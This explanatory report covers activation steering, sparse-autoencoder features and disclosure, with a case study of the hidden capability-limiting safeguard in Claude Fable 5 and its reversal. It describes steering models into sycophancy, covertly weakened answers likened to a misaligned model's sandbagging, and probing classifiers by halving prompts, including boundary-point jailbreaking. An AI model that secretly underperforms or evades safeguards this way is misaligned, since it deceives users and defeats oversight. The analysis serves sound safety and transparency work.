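# Telling users that a language model's internal features can be, or have been, steered

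## What a feature is and how changing it alters a model's answers

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes many intermediate numbers. Steering means changing those numbers while the model runs to change what it writes. A developer can steer a model to be more cautious, less flattering or worse at a chosen kind of work, and the reader sees only ordinary text. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a model, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that could steer it without the user's knowledge. The company changed those safeguards within days. What users should be told about steering depends a good deal on what it does inside a model and how well anyone can describe its effects beforehand.

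### Activations and features

A model first turns each token of the text into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) writes this as A₁ = E(X), A₂ = B₂(A₁), A₃ = B₃(A₂) and so on, where X is the text, E converts tokens into numbers and each B is the computation in one layer. A last step turns the final lists into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list that a model computes at a given layer for a given piece of text.

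An activation can be a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number seldom means much alone, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list. If we picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, a pattern is a direction in that space. A feature is a direction that tends to appear with a recognisable concept or behaviour, such as a city, a bug in a program, or flattery. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that models store concepts as directions. A second assumption, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model can hold many more features than an activation has numbers, because a space with many dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

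To find these directions, researchers train a second, much smaller kind of network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations. One half of it, the encoder, converts an activation into a far longer list of feature values. The other half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from them:

activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The encoder computes each f as a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and large feature values. The penalty on size drives most of the values to zero, so a handful of active features accounts for any one token. A person can then read the texts on which a feature is active and guess what it stands for.

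Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, showed that this works on a one-layer toy model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on a token on average. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and on photographs of it. The set of features was incomplete, and nobody can yet publish a full list of what is steerable in a model. The rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35% unexplained, and roughly 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

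### Adding, clamping and removing

Here h is an activation and v is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The product h·v, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, gives the amount of the feature in h. There are three basic ways to change this amount.

- Adding a vector: h' = h + a·v. The number a is the steering strength, and a negative a pushes away from the feature.
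- Clamping to a fixed value c: h' = h + (c − h·v)v.
- Removing the direction: h' = h − (h·v)v.

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and that v = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·v = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

| Operation | New activation | Amount of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Add, with a = 5 | (6, 5) | 7.6 |
| Clamp, with c = 10 | (7.44, 6.92) | 10 |
| Remove | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |

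A second text has the activation (−1, 2), so its feature amount is 1. Adding the same vector raises this to 6, which keeps the difference between the two texts' feature amounts the same. Clamping sets it to 10, as it did for the first text, and removal sets it to 0. Clamping therefore changes the feature amount more in a text where the feature was weak, and a developer who reports only the clamp value has not reported how much any particular answer changed.

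The procedure is the same with a sparse autoencoder, except that the encoder's value f replaces h·v. At every token, Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the part that the autoencoder could rebuild and a remainder. They set one feature in the rebuilt part to a chosen value, left the remainder alone, and ran the later layers on the result. A setting of "5×" means five times the highest value that the feature reached on the autoencoder's training data. Interesting results usually required values outside the natural range, typically between −10× and 10×. At ±100× the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. The researchers suspect that values outside the natural range are necessary because related features normally rise together, and they were changing only one.

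The researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet a message from a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, the model replied that the saying was old and well known. With a feature for sycophantic praise clamped to 5×, it called the saying brilliant and the user "an unmatched genius".

### Steering vectors from contrasting prompts

A developer who already knows which behaviour to change does not need an autoencoder. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, started from multiple-choice questions and made two copies of each, one ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and one with the letter of its opposite. They ran both copies through the model, recorded the activations at the answer letter, and averaged the differences:

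v = average of (activation with the behaviour − activation without it)

In two dimensions, suppose one question gives (4, 6) with the flattering answer and (1, 1) with the candid one, a difference of (3, 5). Suppose another gives (5, 4) and (2, 1), a difference of (3, 3). The average difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), the same v as in the example above. Subtraction cancels whatever the two copies share, such as the subject of the question, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the effect of chance differences in wording.

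Making one vector took less than five minutes on a single graphics processor. Panickssery and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model about eating only dessert at every meal. With a sycophancy vector added at strength 2, the model agreed delightedly. When they subtracted the vector at the same strength, it politely explained why the diet was unhealthy.

Researchers use different methods to build a "sycophancy vector", and the name doesn't show which one they used. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses pairs of examples that end with the same answer token, so the vector cannot simply encode the difference between two letters. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) uses 100 questions in which the user states a mistaken belief, averages over all the tokens of the answer, and adds the vector at three neighbouring layers. These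 methods may not produce the same direction.

Researchers have not settled which source of vectors is better. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) favours autoencoders, arguing that vectors from contrasting prompts can be unstable and hard to interpret. Templeton and colleagues compared the two on seven concepts where feature steering had already worked. Vectors built from one or a few examples did as well as features on two concepts and failed to steer usefully on the other five, including sycophancy. But the choice of concepts favoured the features, and the researchers expected that vectors built from more examples might do as well or better.

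### Why a label is a hypothesis

People, or other language models, name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, so the name is a guess based on correlation. To test their labels, Templeton and colleagues checked both whether the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour to match. They point out that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something and yet have no function.

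Researchers found a feature that was active on a misspelt variable name in a Python program, which suggested that it detected typing errors. But it was inactive on the same misspelling in English prose and active on division by zero, so they relabelled it as a feature for errors in code. When they steered the model by clamping the feature to 3× on a correct program, the model wrote an error message for a fault that did not exist.

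A feature's label can also mislead people about what turning the feature up will do. The same researchers describe a feature for awareness of gender bias in professions. Someone who read only that description might well turn the feature up in the hope of fairer answers. Before the researchers changed the feature, the model alternated between "he" and "she" when asked to complete a sentence about a nurse. When they clamped the feature to 5×, the model replied that a feminine pronoun was typical and wrote only feminine examples.

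O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar gap between a feature's activity and its effect. They recorded which features were active while Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and then amplified candidates. Some raised the rate of refusal, but others that were active in the same refusal did not. The researchers say that a feature "mediates" a behaviour if intervening on it reliably changes the behaviour. This definition allows the feature to affect other things too. Amplifying their refusal feature also lowered the model's scores on unrelated tests of knowledge and reasoning, an off-target effect.

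A single label, such as "sycophancy", can also cover several directions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector made from opinion examples moved the rate of opinion sycophancy over a range of 59%, while one made from factual examples moved it over 19%. In Gemma-3-12B, the two vectors worked about equally well. So "this model's sycophancy can be steered" may describe one mechanism in one model and two in another. A published warning is safer if it describes the behaviour that was tested instead of using the label.

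### Other routes to the same answer

A user cannot conclude from an oddly flattering or weak answer that the model was steered, because a developer can produce the same text in other ways.

Changing the prompt means adding or rewriting text that the model reads, often in a "system prompt" that the user never sees. This changes the activations too, but only because the input changed. Fine-tuning means training the model further, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine how each layer computes. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes, so a developer can apply it to one request and drop it for the next. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning can also be switched on and off, because it trains only a small set of weights, which a developer can store separately and load when needed. Fallback sends the request to a different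 model. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on tests, risks and safeguards published with Fable 5, describes classifiers that look for requests in certain high-risk areas and pass them to an older Opus model.

These routes can be hard to tell apart by their results. Panickssery and colleagues measured how much probability a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave to answers that accept being modified by its developers. The average was 0.57 by default, 0.79 with a system prompt that asked for the behaviour, 0.83 with steering alone and 0.93 with both. Nobody could tell from one such answer which of the four settings had produced it. Developers may also treat the methods as interchangeable. The original system card for Fable 5, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, listed prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as ways to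 implement one hidden safeguard. If a duty to disclose covered only steering, developers could easily avoid it by switching to another method on that list.

### Who can steer

Steering requires access to a model's activations while it runs. The developer of a closed model has that access in production, but ordinary chat users do not. A business that pays only to send and receive text can change the prompt but cannot edit the activations directly.

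Some companies sell or lend access to a model's features. In early 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire offered a trial tool for two Llama models. A customer typed a request such as "be funny", and the software chose which features to change and by how much. The customer may then serve the steered model to people who have never heard of either company.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also steer it. The experiments on Llama, Gemma and Phi-3 all used weights that the models' developers had released. Hobbyists steer models too. In *the eiffel tower llama*, dlouapre tried to make Llama 3.1 8B obsessed with the Eiffel Tower using a sparse autoencoder, and found it harder than expected. The developer of an open model can warn that a feature is steerable, but only whoever runs a copy knows whether the feature is being steered.

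### Three kinds of disclosure

A feature warning is a published statement that a particular feature can be steered, with a description of the effect. In a policy statement, a developer says in general terms that it may alter the model's answers to certain kinds of request. A per-response notice is a message to the user that this answer was altered, refused or handed to another model. The table gives an invented wording of each for flattery, and the feature warning is based on the roses experiment.

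| Disclosure | The user's question | Example for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Feature warning | What can steering this feature do to an answer? | "This model has a feature linked to excessive praise. In one test at 5× its usual maximum, the model praised a user for inventing a well-known saying." |
| Policy statement | Does this developer alter answers to requests like mine? | "When you ask for feedback on your writing, we may steer the model to flatter less." |
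| Per-response notice | Did that happen to the answer I am reading? | "We steered the model to flatter less in this answer." |

The feature warning, the policy statement and the notice cannot replace one another. Someone who has read only the feature warning knows what steered flattery can look like, but not whether anyone is steering the model. A writer who has read only the policy statement can't tell whether a lukewarm verdict on her short story came from steering or from the story itself. With the notice she can tell, but without the feature warning she doesn't know what else the change might have affected.

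Fable 5 provides real examples of two of the three. Its original system card included a policy statement about the hidden safeguards, which said that affected answers would carry no notice. After the revision, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a user whose request triggers a classifier always sees the switch to Opus 4.8, which is a per-response notice of fallback. The closest thing to the third, a feature warning, is the research literature. The roses experiment has most of the content such a warning would need, but Templeton and colleagues wrote it up for other researchers, and they tested how a model reacts to steering, not how readers react to being told about it.

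## The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5 and why Anthropic made them visible

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners, while Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, because Anthropic feared that people could use the unrestricted model for large cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. Most of these safeguards were visible to users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on launch day that they sent certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers) to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Another safeguard, the only one that could involve steering, operated without users' knowledge.

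### What Anthropic disclosed at launch

Anthropic's launch post named the areas in which classifiers would pass a request to Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the post's promise: "Users will be informed whenever this occurs." The post did not mention the safeguards for requests about building AI models, which Anthropic described only in section 1.5 of the 319-page system card.

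*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces that section as it stood on 9 June. Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as those involving pretraining pipelines (the systems that run the first and largest phase of a model's training), the infrastructure for training one model across many machines, and the design of machine-learning chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less well and without telling the user. Anthropic would do this through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and it expected little other change in the model's behaviour.

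The words "such as" mean the list may be incomplete, and Anthropic has not disclosed which method it used on which request. It may have used all three, or mostly one. No one outside the company can therefore identify a particular answer as steered. The case is still good evidence of what a developer was prepared to do without telling users, and of how people reacted when they found out.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. First, it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equal safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Second, its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but a contract does little to stop the customers most willing to break it. Neither reason explains why the safeguard had to be hidden, and Anthropic addressed that question only after the protests.

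Some press accounts got the mechanism wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5 would quietly reroute requests to a lesser model, though the original card had expressly ruled this out. The error matters for judging what users lost, because Opus 4.8 has published test results, whereas Anthropic had published none for the weakened version of Fable 5.

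### What 0.03% of traffic could mean for one organisation

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations", so it could affect a much larger share of those organisations' requests.

Suppose that all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations. If these used Fable 5 about as much as the average customer, they would send 0.1% of all traffic, and the affected requests, at 0.03% of all traffic, would make up 30% of theirs. If they used it ten times as much, the share would fall to 3%. AI laboratories are probably heavy users, which makes the lower figure more likely. But Anthropic said "fewer than" 0.1%, and a smaller group would raise the share.

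The estimate was also a forecast made before launch. Anthropic did not break it down into requests it meant to catch and harmless ones the classifier would flag by mistake. It did not publish any measure of how much worse the affected answers would be either, so customers could not judge the severity from the 0.03% figure alone.

### The reversal

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that protests began within hours of the release. On 10 June, Willison (2026) quoted the passage from the card in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* and wrote that he believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

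The critics objected to the restriction and to its secrecy, often both at once. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that the restriction would increase Anthropic's lead, because the company would go on using its best model for frontier research while hampering others who tried to do the same. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect told WIRED, in remarks that The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* repeats, that the company seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to the secrecy, calling it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the "secret sabotage" would strengthen people who dismiss AI safety as an excuse for monopoly.

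Anthropic made the safeguards visible but kept the restriction. It told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Its account for developers then described the new arrangement in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in full in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. On the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model, a flagged request would return a reason for the refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

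On 11 June Anthropic replaced section 1.5 of the system card. According to the changelog, Anthropic also deleted a footnote about the alignment properties of models running the earlier safeguards, and reworded a passage on model welfare to show that it concerned the first version. Readers of the revised card can still learn that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". But section 1.5 no longer lists the three methods, and "runtime modification" could describe more than one of them. The fuller wording is still available in posts that quoted it.

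Outsiders had almost no time to study the hidden safeguard in use, both because of the reversal and because users lost access to Fable 5 three days after launch, as *fable and mythos model welfare* records. Anthropic later restored access.

### The argument for silence

Anthropic said in its apology that it chose a hidden safeguard because it could give it a narrower target, and so release the model quickly with few false positives. A visible safeguard would have taken longer, because people can probe it and it therefore has to be robust.

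Visible notices do make a classifier easier to probe. Suppose a 1,000-word request contains one phrase that triggers the classifier. An attacker who sees a notice each time can send half of the text, check whether it is flagged, and keep halving the part that contains the phrase. About ten attempts would isolate it, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves roughly one. Real classifiers weigh a whole passage, so real attacks are less tidy, but they exploit the same feedback. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* cites "boundary-point jailbreaking", a method from the UK's AI Security Institute that repeatedly rewrites prompts according to whether Anthropic's classifiers flag them.

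Without a notice, the attacker has to infer from the answers whether the safeguard was active, which is far slower. In a hypothetical case, the safeguard might lower the rate of correct answers from 60% to 50%. By the usual formula for comparing proportions, the attacker would then need to grade roughly 400 answers to each of two versions of a request to have a good chance of detecting the difference. An honest researcher who wanted to know whether the safeguard had affected her own work would face the same task, probably with less time and money.

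The claim about narrowness follows from the one about probing. A developer can set a classifier's boundary closer to the requests it really wants to stop, and so catch less harmless work, if attackers can't find that boundary. Anthropic acted as though it believed this when it announced the change and warned, through Goldman, that users might see more false positives. A reader who commented on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* described what was probably a false positive. The model switched to Opus 4.8 while he was checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint. He said that the answer was good and that he would not have known about the switch without the notice.

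Later evidence weakens the case for hiding the safeguards permanently. Anthropic's help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, lists frontier model development among the three categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. The page gives no rates and calls the safeguards intentionally broad, so Anthropic may not count every blocked harmless request as a mistake. Still, by Anthropic's account, the visible version had become one of its more precise classifiers within about three months. That fits the company's original explanation, which was mostly about releasing the model quickly.

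The help page also describes another way to discourage probing. If a classifier in one of those three categories blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic still charges for it, "to disrupt coordinated attacks". This is hard on users whose innocent requests are blocked by mistake, but they can at least see the charge and complain about it.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* asks why, if hidden safeguards resist attack better, Anthropic didn't use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a successful attack could do more damage. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic already had classifiers for those areas, built over several model releases, but had less to start from for AI development and hid the safeguards there to compensate for an immature classifier.

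It is less clear whether keeping the safeguards hidden would have held off a determined rival. Two commenters on the same post disagreed. One expected a state-backed team to work out the pattern within hours and then treat weakened answers as refusals. The other replied that someone who has never seen the model at full strength has nothing to compare a weakened answer with. The reply seems stronger when the weakening is slight, but it applies equally to university researchers and small companies, who were not Anthropic's main concern.

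### The argument for notices

The most practical objection to hiding safeguards is that it stops users from reporting errors. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* says complaints about visible refusals made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise. When a hidden safeguard affects a user by mistake, the user doesn't know there is anything to report. Anthropic could still check a sample of flagged requests itself, but its staff would have to guess the purpose of work that the customer could have explained. On its current help page, Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and says these reports help it narrow the safeguards.

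Hidden changes also spoil measurements. Visible fallbacks complicated evaluation too, but evaluators could account for them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured the service as customers would get it, including fallbacks. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, took part in testing before launch and counted a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index.

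Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks done through a command line, show what such a count makes possible. Anthropic reports average scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5, 82.7% for Opus 4.8 and 84.3% for Fable 5, which fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. If the flagged trials had been typical ones, and Opus 4.8 had done as well on them as it usually does, Fable 5 should have scored about

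0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%.

The real score was 2.6 points lower. Perhaps the flagged tasks were harder than the rest, or switching models partway through a task hurts performance, or the gap is chance. Someone with a record of the fallbacks can look at those trials and find out. If the safeguard were hidden, nobody outside Anthropic would have that record, and an evaluator would publish a score that was too low for the unrestricted model without knowing by how much.

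The same thing can happen to a researcher who uses the model as a tool. If Fable 5 writes the code for an experiment and the experiment fails because the code is deliberately mediocre, she may conclude that her idea was wrong. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that AI safety researchers could not tell whether their projects would set off the safeguard and hesitated to use Fable 5. The post is one person's account of conversations with friends over a day, but the uncertainty it describes follows from the card, because much safety research involves training models and Anthropic had defined the safeguard's target by examples.

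#### How far doubt should spread

A further argument is that silence casts doubt on answers that nobody has altered. How much doubt is reasonable depends heavily on who the user is. Suppose that Fable 5 gives a bad answer to 10% of hard questions when it runs normally and to 50% when the hidden safeguard is active. (Again, both figures are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that the safeguard was active, given a bad answer, is

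0.5p ÷ (0.5p + 0.1(1 − p)),

where p is the share of the user's requests that it affects. For someone at the overall average, p is 0.0003 and the result is about 0.15%. A person writing a shopping site who blames a bug on the hidden safeguard is almost certainly wrong. For an organisation with 30% of its requests affected, as in the earlier example, the result is about 68%, and suspicion is quite reasonable.

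The card did not let people work out which group they were in. Someone training small models at a university might have had a p of zero or of 0.3. Anthropic could correctly say that the safeguards affected almost no one, but thousands of people near the boundary would still have a reason to distrust their results. A notice on every affected answer removes this problem, as long as users believe the notices are complete.

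#### Changes in scope, and sabotage

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also warns that a developer could widen a hidden safeguard without anyone noticing. Users might sense that the model had got worse, but they couldn't tell a broader safeguard from an ordinary decline in quality. Changes to visible safeguards are easier to trace. For example, the help page dates a change to the biology classifier to 6 August 2026, so users whose requests began or stopped falling back around then could connect that to the classifier change.

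The post compares hidden weakening to a behaviour that safety researchers fear from a misaligned model, which is appearing to help while secretly holding back. The developer would be responsible rather than the model, but the user would see the same thing. In its system card, Anthropic considers the risk that the model might undermine research at other AI companies of its own accord. Anthropic expects that staff at those companies would be fairly likely to notice serious attempts, either in the model's visible reasoning or because its actions were clumsy. But staff who know that the developer sometimes weakens answers on purpose have an innocent explanation for such signs, and may look into them less carefully.

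#### An objection from ordinary training

A defender of hidden safeguards could reply that developers already shape every answer in ways users never see. Training makes a model reluctant on some subjects and weaker on others, and no one attaches a notice to every resulting sentence. This is a fair objection to any rule requiring notices for all influences on a model.

This argument is weaker against notices for changes that a developer makes request by request. Training affects everyone who uses a given version of the model, so outsiders can test that version and publish what they find. The Fable 5 safeguard depended on a classifier's decision about each request, which only Anthropic could see. A chip designer who read a published test of Fable 5 on ordinary programming would have learned nothing about the answers she was getting. A notice is most useful when the developer treats users of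 the same model differently.

### What each disclosure would have told a researcher

A university researcher might ask Fable 5 why her software for training a model across several hundred chips runs slowly, and the model might suggest a change that makes no difference. The table compares what she could have learned from the disclosures Anthropic made and from two it did not make.

| Disclosure | What she would have learned | What she would still not know |
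|---|---|---|
| Launch post, 9 June | Fable 5 passes some requests in other fields to Opus 4.8 and tells the user | That Anthropic restricts her own field |
| Original system card (a policy statement) | Anthropic may weaken answers to requests like hers without a notice | Whether it weakened this one, by what method and how much |
| Feature warning (none published) | What steering of this kind tends to do to technical answers | Whether Anthropic steered this answer |
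| Per-response notice of steering (never used) | Anthropic steered the model for this answer | How large the effect was, and what else it changed |
| Per-response notice of fallback (after the reversal) | Opus 4.8 wrote this answer | What in her request set off the classifier |

The launch post would have done her the most harm, because it said that Anthropic informs users when a safeguard is triggered. Seeing no notice, she would naturally conclude that she had Fable 5's best effort. A promise to notify people about some interventions gives them a reason to trust every answer without a notice. If the developer keeps other interventions hidden, the promise misleads them even if every sentence in it is true.

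The policy statement in the card would have corrected that impression, if she had found it. She would also have known to look elsewhere for help with this kind of work, and could have given the question to another company's model and compared the answers.

When Anthropic replaced hidden weakening with visible fallback, it changed both the safeguard's method and its visibility. It could have kept the original methods and added a notice. It has not explained why it didn't, but fallback lets users look up roughly how much performance they have lost. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Anthropic reports 80% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, another coding test, the scores are 29.3% and 13.4%. Anthropic published no such comparison for Fable 5 with the hidden safeguard active, so users told only that an answer had been steered would have been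 much less able to judge it.

This limits the case's value as evidence about steering notices. The public reacted to a policy statement about secret interventions, and later to fallback notices. Nobody received a notice that Anthropic had steered an answer, so it is unclear whether people would have found one acceptable or understood it.

### The model welfare passage

Section 7.6 of the system card contains the only public details of how the first safeguard affected the model. The section covers model welfare, or whether AI systems might have experiences or interests that matter morally. Anthropic says early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and "apparent distress" in deployed copies of Mythos 5. It then monitored signs of distress in the model's outward behaviour and with probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's activations. It reports that the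 launched version did not increase these signs compared with the model without the safeguard, but it publishes no figures.

Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. The company also says Mythos 5 prefers the visible fallback to the first version but still expresses some concerns about the fallback.

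*fable and mythos model welfare* argues that the safeguards were obviously likely to distress the model, that Anthropic had direct warning of this from the interviews, and that a failure to detect distress makes the company's other welfare findings less convincing. It also notes that in separate interviews Mythos 5 expressed concern about feature steering outside safety and research. These interviews are weak evidence about experience, because a model's answers depend on its training and on how the interviewer frames the question. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as unusually doubtful about its own reports.

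For users, the reasoning failures are the more informative finding, whatever one thinks about welfare. Anthropic wanted to make the model less effective at one kind of work, but the prototypes repeatedly made its reasoning break down. If those prototypes used steering, this was an off-target effect in deployed copies of a commercial model. But Anthropic does not name the method, say how often the failures happened or give examples. In section 1.5 of the original card, it did not mention the failures and predicted minimal impact on behaviour beyond the intended loss of effectiveness. The fixes before launch may have justified that prediction, but readers can't tell without the test results.

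### Notices since June

The revised card describes different notices for the apps and the API. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request goes to the latest Opus model instead of Fable 5, and the user sees which model answered. On the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a category for the refusal. A company that builds on the API can choose to have an Opus model answer instead, and its software then receives a record of the switch. The company decides whether to tell its own customers, so someone using Fable 5 through its product may not learn of the switch, even though Anthropic has sent a notice.

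According to the help page, which covers both Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, the answer carries a label naming the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or send it to a weaker model themselves. Anthropic also warns that the classifiers scan all of the model's input, including files, search results and stored memories. A user may get a notice because of text that she didn't write and perhaps hasn't seen.

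The page still lists frontier model development as a restricted area, with slightly different examples: distributed training infrastructure, chip design, and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. It omits pretraining pipelines, which the June card mentioned, but both lists are only examples, so the omission doesn't prove that Anthropic has stopped restricting requests about them.

According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe on Claude Opus 5 reads activations on every request to look for cybersecurity risks, and requests that the safeguards catch fall back to Opus 4.8, which happens less often than on Fable 5. This is not steering, because the probe doesn't change the activations. The fallback changes which model answers the user, and a notice of the fallback covers that change.

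Anthropic steers its models in testing. The Fable 5 card describes experiments in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, to see whether it behaved differently when it did not appear to recognise a test. The steered answers go to researchers, not customers.

For answers that customers do receive, Anthropic's help page now mentions only blocking and switching. In its apology, the company said that users "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place", which is a statement of principle rather than a promise never to steer without notice. That the help page doesn't mention steering is weak evidence that none takes place, since the June launch post also listed only the visible safeguards.

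## How large and how reliable the effects of steering are

Nobody outside Anthropic can write a feature warning for Fable 5's hidden safeguard without test results from the company. Researchers have measured steering in other models, mostly small ones with publicly available weights, and their results suggest what a warning could truthfully claim. None of these experiments tested how people react to warnings.

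### Measuring an effect

To measure what steering does, researchers give a model the same prompts with and without it, at several strengths. They score the answers for the behaviour they meant to change, for quality, and for behaviours they meant to leave alone. Suppose that a developer steers a model towards flattery and gets these results (the figures are invented):

| Steering strength | Flattering answers | Coherent answers | Correct answers on a history quiz |
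|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 99% | 80% |
| 2 | 35% | 98% | 79% |
| 4 | 60% | 91% | 72% |
| 8 | 30% | 35% | 28% |

A steering strength of 4 raises the rate of flattery from a baseline of 20% to 60% and lowers the quiz score by 8 points. At a strength of 8, the rate of flattery is lower than at 4 because most of the answers no longer make sense. The effect follows a dose-response curve, as in medicine, so a developer who tests only one strength doesn't learn what happens at others.

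The scoring is often the weakest part. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but users mostly ask for free text. Researchers usually have another language model score free text, and its judgments may differ from a person's.

### Anthropic's study of 29 features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early systematic test of steering on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The model is now long out of date, but later researchers still cite the study as a starting point. The team took 29 features related to social bias and political views from the 34-million-feature autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues had trained. They added each feature's direction at strengths between −20 and 20 and tested the model on exam-style questions about many academic subjects (MMLU) and medical research (PubMedQA). They then looked for changes in bias on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of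 nine kinds of social bias, and in answers to opinion questions about abortion and immigration.

Steering between −5 and 5 did little damage to the exam scores, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The researchers called the range a "sweet spot" and were surprised that all 29 features shared it. The same range may not hold for the millions of features they didn't test.

The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example of steering outside the range, using the same unfinished sentence about a nurse and the feature labelled "gender bias awareness". At a steering strength of 5, the model again wrote "she", but at 12 it wrote about elementary-school teachers instead of the nurse.

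The same feature produced the study's best-known off-target effect. As the steering strength rose from −5 to 5, the gender bias score rose by 10% and the age bias score rose by 13%, although the feature is not especially active in text about age. A user would probably see a smaller change, because both figures compare two steered models, and going from no steering to 5 covers only half of that range.

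Steering also had unexpected effects on answers to political questions. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. (Anthropic appears to mean percentage points, since it also describes a drop from 25% to almost zero as a decrease of 25%.) The same feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed them by only 3.9%, so someone choosing between the two by label would have picked the one with the weaker effect.

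The most hopeful result came from two features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance". Turning up either one tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories. With the multiple-perspectives feature at a strength of 5, the overall bias score fell by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%. Anthropic gives no such figures for the neutrality feature, which also made the model somewhat less accurate on BBQ. A model that had become reluctant to commit to an answer would show both lower bias and lower accuracy, so a lower bias score isn't always an improvement for the user.

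Prompting had unexpected effects too. Durmus reports that when the model was told to hold various views on abortion, its share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 13% to 83%. The highest share came from a prompt to oppose abortion "generally", while a prompt to oppose it strongly produced 68%. The abortion prompts also shifted the share of anti-immigration answers, which ranged from 16% to 51%, so off-target effects are not a risk unique to steering.

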